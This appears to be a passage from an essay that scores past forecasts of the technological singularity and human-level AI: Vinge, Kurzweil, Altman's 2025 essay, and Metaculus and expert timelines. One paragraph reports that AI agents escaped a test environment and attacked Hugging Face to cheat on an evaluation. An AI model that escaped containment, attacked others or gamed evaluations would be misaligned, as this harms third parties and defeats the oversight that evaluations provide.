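The failures are weak evidence about how well forecasting from computer hardware works. Good had no measured trend to extrapolate, Adams based his forecast on coal, and Moravec's early dates depended on somebody spending billions. The forecasts that do extrapolate from hardware give dates from 2029 onward, so they have hardly been tested yet.

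Moravec's hardware forecast is already close to coming true. He expected home computers to perform 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030, and Google's TPU v6e chip offers about twice that for every 1,000 dollars, although this is the theoretical maximum for the chip alone and its operations are simpler than Moravec's instructions. It is less certain that human-like machines will follow by 2030, since supercomputers passed his 1988 estimate of the brain's power well before 2010 without becoming anything like a mind.

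### What would fulfil Vinge's forecast by 2030

Vinge's essay contains two dated forecasts. The first, in the abstract, is that the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. This is almost impossible to score, because nobody can be sure the means exist until someone has used them. The second is that superhuman intelligence itself, which Vinge called the essence of the singularity, would arrive between 2005 and 2030. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", so cheap computing and a booming AI industry would not be enough to fulfil this forecast.

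Vinge did not count high test scores as the singularity. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in 1993. He saw mass unemployment as only a symptom, and expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs before the singularity, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter because it covers every intellectual activity. A fair test for 2030 might be whether some machine, or combination of people and machines, is clearly better than the best unaided people at nearly all intellectual work and is driving progress. No system met that standard in late 2026, and even AI research still depended on people.

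Vinge also expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and to surprise even the researchers who set it off. If he was right, a lack of obvious signs in 2026 doesn't rule out a transition by 2030. But the same expectation makes the forecast hard to reject before then.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that "the takeoff has started". He cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive. He also said AI tools were helping people build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He thought 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out novel insights, and 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

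Yet the same essay describes humanity as only "close to building digital superintelligence", so Altman was not claiming that the singularity in Vinge's sense had happened. He meant a gradual process in which each new wonder soon becomes routine and the change feels manageable as people live through it. He also wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is "one smooth curve". This is true, but it weakens his announcement, because such a curve can't show that a takeoff began in 2025 rather than 1995.

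Altman went further a year later. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk posted much the same on X. Their remarks followed the news that agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation.

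Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group denied that this was the singularity. The models were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson would want to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself. Vinge's definition requires neither, since a superhuman machine might do exactly what its makers asked. But Jackson was right that the break-out proved little, because escaping from a badly secured computer takes hacking skill that people without superhuman intelligence also have.

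Other replies to the 2025 essay were mostly about different questions. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon*, reported a heated debate on social media and thought new research supported Altman. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the word "gentle" and argued that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords* (2026) complained that many of Altman's statements sound like sales pitches and that his thesis seemed to be that AI is "all upside". The "all upside" description is a little unfair, because the essay predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear and calls for solving the alignment problem first. But Altman and Musk both run companies that sell AI, so their word alone is weak evidence that the singularity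 has begun.

### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil's main dates are still in the future, but he also made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups together give the 86% success rate that his admirers often repeat.

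Kurzweil reasonably complained that his critics tended to pick out a few failures and ignore the rest. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, avoided this problem by having volunteers judge the predictions in random order. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false, and one worked through the whole list. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia judged the predictions more harshly, but its assessment was neither blinded nor randomised.

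In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* reported that the volunteers called more than half of the predictions simply false.

| Assessment | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 86% | 2% | 12% partially correct |
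| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 30% | 57% | about 13% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

Different deadlines explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's and Armstrong's scores for the 2009 predictions. Kurzweil counted predictions as essentially correct if they were only a few years off, because he had made them for decades rather than single years. But Armstrong also allowed extra time, until 2011, and Kurzweil's score would still be 78% without the 12 predictions he counted as essentially correct.

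The bigger difference is in how people read the predictions. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also defended a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by citing image sensors, whose makers stacked their circuits. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil calls something common once anyone can buy it, whereas most people mean that it is no surprise to see it. Armstrong also told his volunteers to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, not whether it looked impressive afterwards. Some volunteers may have marked a prediction false because they had never heard of an existing product, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 percentage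 points.

Splitting up the predictions also changes the score. Kurzweil expected intelligent roads for long-distance travel and conventional local ones. Armstrong's list counts these as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50% on the pair for getting only the obvious half right.

The percentages are hard to interpret because no one has a good estimate of what an ordinary guesser would score. The programmer Dan Luu offers a rough comparison. He graded the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited for the 86% figure, and found 7% of them accurate. By similarly strict standards, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil may therefore be a fairly typical futurist whose predictions are unusually easy to check, though IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found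 even his predictions hard to score.

Which predictions failed matters more for the singularity argument, because Kurzweil did worst on hardware, where his law should have helped him most. Armstrong's 34 volunteers were unanimous on only five of his predictions for 2019. They judged all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or telepresence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. Kurzweil also expected carbon nanotube circuits to be widespread by then, but chips were still made of silicon. His software predictions did better. Machine translation and speech recognition became good enough for everyday conversation in the late 2010s, which few people would have forecast from the methods of 1999.

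Two of his predictions for 2019 seemed to come true a year late, for a reason unrelated to his law. He had expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely, and in 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic forced people to teach and meet that way.

### Which of Kurzweil's dates have moved

Kurzweil has kept his main dates steady. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. He narrowed this to 2029 in his 1999 book and repeated that date in his books of 2005 and 2024. In a talk for *Edge* around 2001, he placed the singularity shortly before the middle of the century, and since 2005 he has dated it to 2045.

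Kurzweil forecast a 1,000-dollar computer with the power of a human brain for 2019 in his 1999 book, 2023 in his 2001 essay and around 2020 in his 2005 book. All three dates have passed, and such hardware still costs far more than 1,000 dollars. Real hardware is eight to eleven years behind his curve, so if his 2029 forecast depended on the price of computing, he should have postponed it. He could reply that AI companies use much larger machines and better algorithms than he assumed. That would be a good defence of the date, but it would mean that his reasoning for it was wrong.

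In 2001, Kurzweil expected that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved this date to 2029, so the forecast had slipped by 18 years in 15. His starting figure was also doubtful. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu puts the actual rise at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. In the *Edge* talk, Kurzweil gave a little over a hundred days a year, which is close to Luu's worldwide figure.

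Kurzweil does not correct for such errors in his 2010 review. He calls the growth of computing "perfectly smooth" over 110 years and says Internet traffic doubles every year, although Odlyzko had already estimated much slower growth. He also extrapolated the curve for computing without accounting for what engineers knew about its causes. Luu recalls that in the early 2000s even undergraduate courses taught that shrinking transistors would soon stop delivering the usual gains in speed.

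### Current forecasts of human-level AI

Newer forecasts rarely start from the number of operations a brain performs. On the forecasting site Metaculus, thousands of people submit estimates and revise them as news arrives. In July 2026, the site's combined forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. The weaker AI must pass a simple Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. It must also do well on tests of language and school mathematics and learn an old video game. The stronger AI must pass a longer and tougher Turing test, show broad knowledge and programming skill, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. Forecasters have no shared model and can use hardware trends, test results or their own judgement.

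The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding definition and gets much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines human-level AI as better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. An expert who gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, with half of that chance before 2050, therefore thinks human-level AI by 2050 is only 40% likely.

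These forecasts depend on experts' beliefs about current systems, and those beliefs may be out of date. The institute noted in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project forecasts the automation of AI research in stages. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. An important input is METR's time horizon, which doubles every 4 to 4.5 months according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The project combines this trend with judgments about how long a horizon is enough to replace a programmer and how much each stage of automation speeds up the next. This method does not require an estimate of the brain's computing power.

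Hardware still matters to these forecasts because longer time horizons have come partly from larger training runs. But better algorithms and bigger budgets now contribute more than cheaper chips, so two forecasters can agree on the future price of computing while their AI forecasts differ by decades.

Kurzweil's 2029 falls between the two Metaculus dates and about twenty years before the experts' median. Vinge's deadline is harder to compare with these forecasts. The Metaculus date for the stronger version is nearly two years after the end of his window, even though that system would only have to match people and Vinge predicted one that would surpass them. But the Metaculus system would also have to assemble a model car, and Vinge's forecast doesn't require physical abilities.
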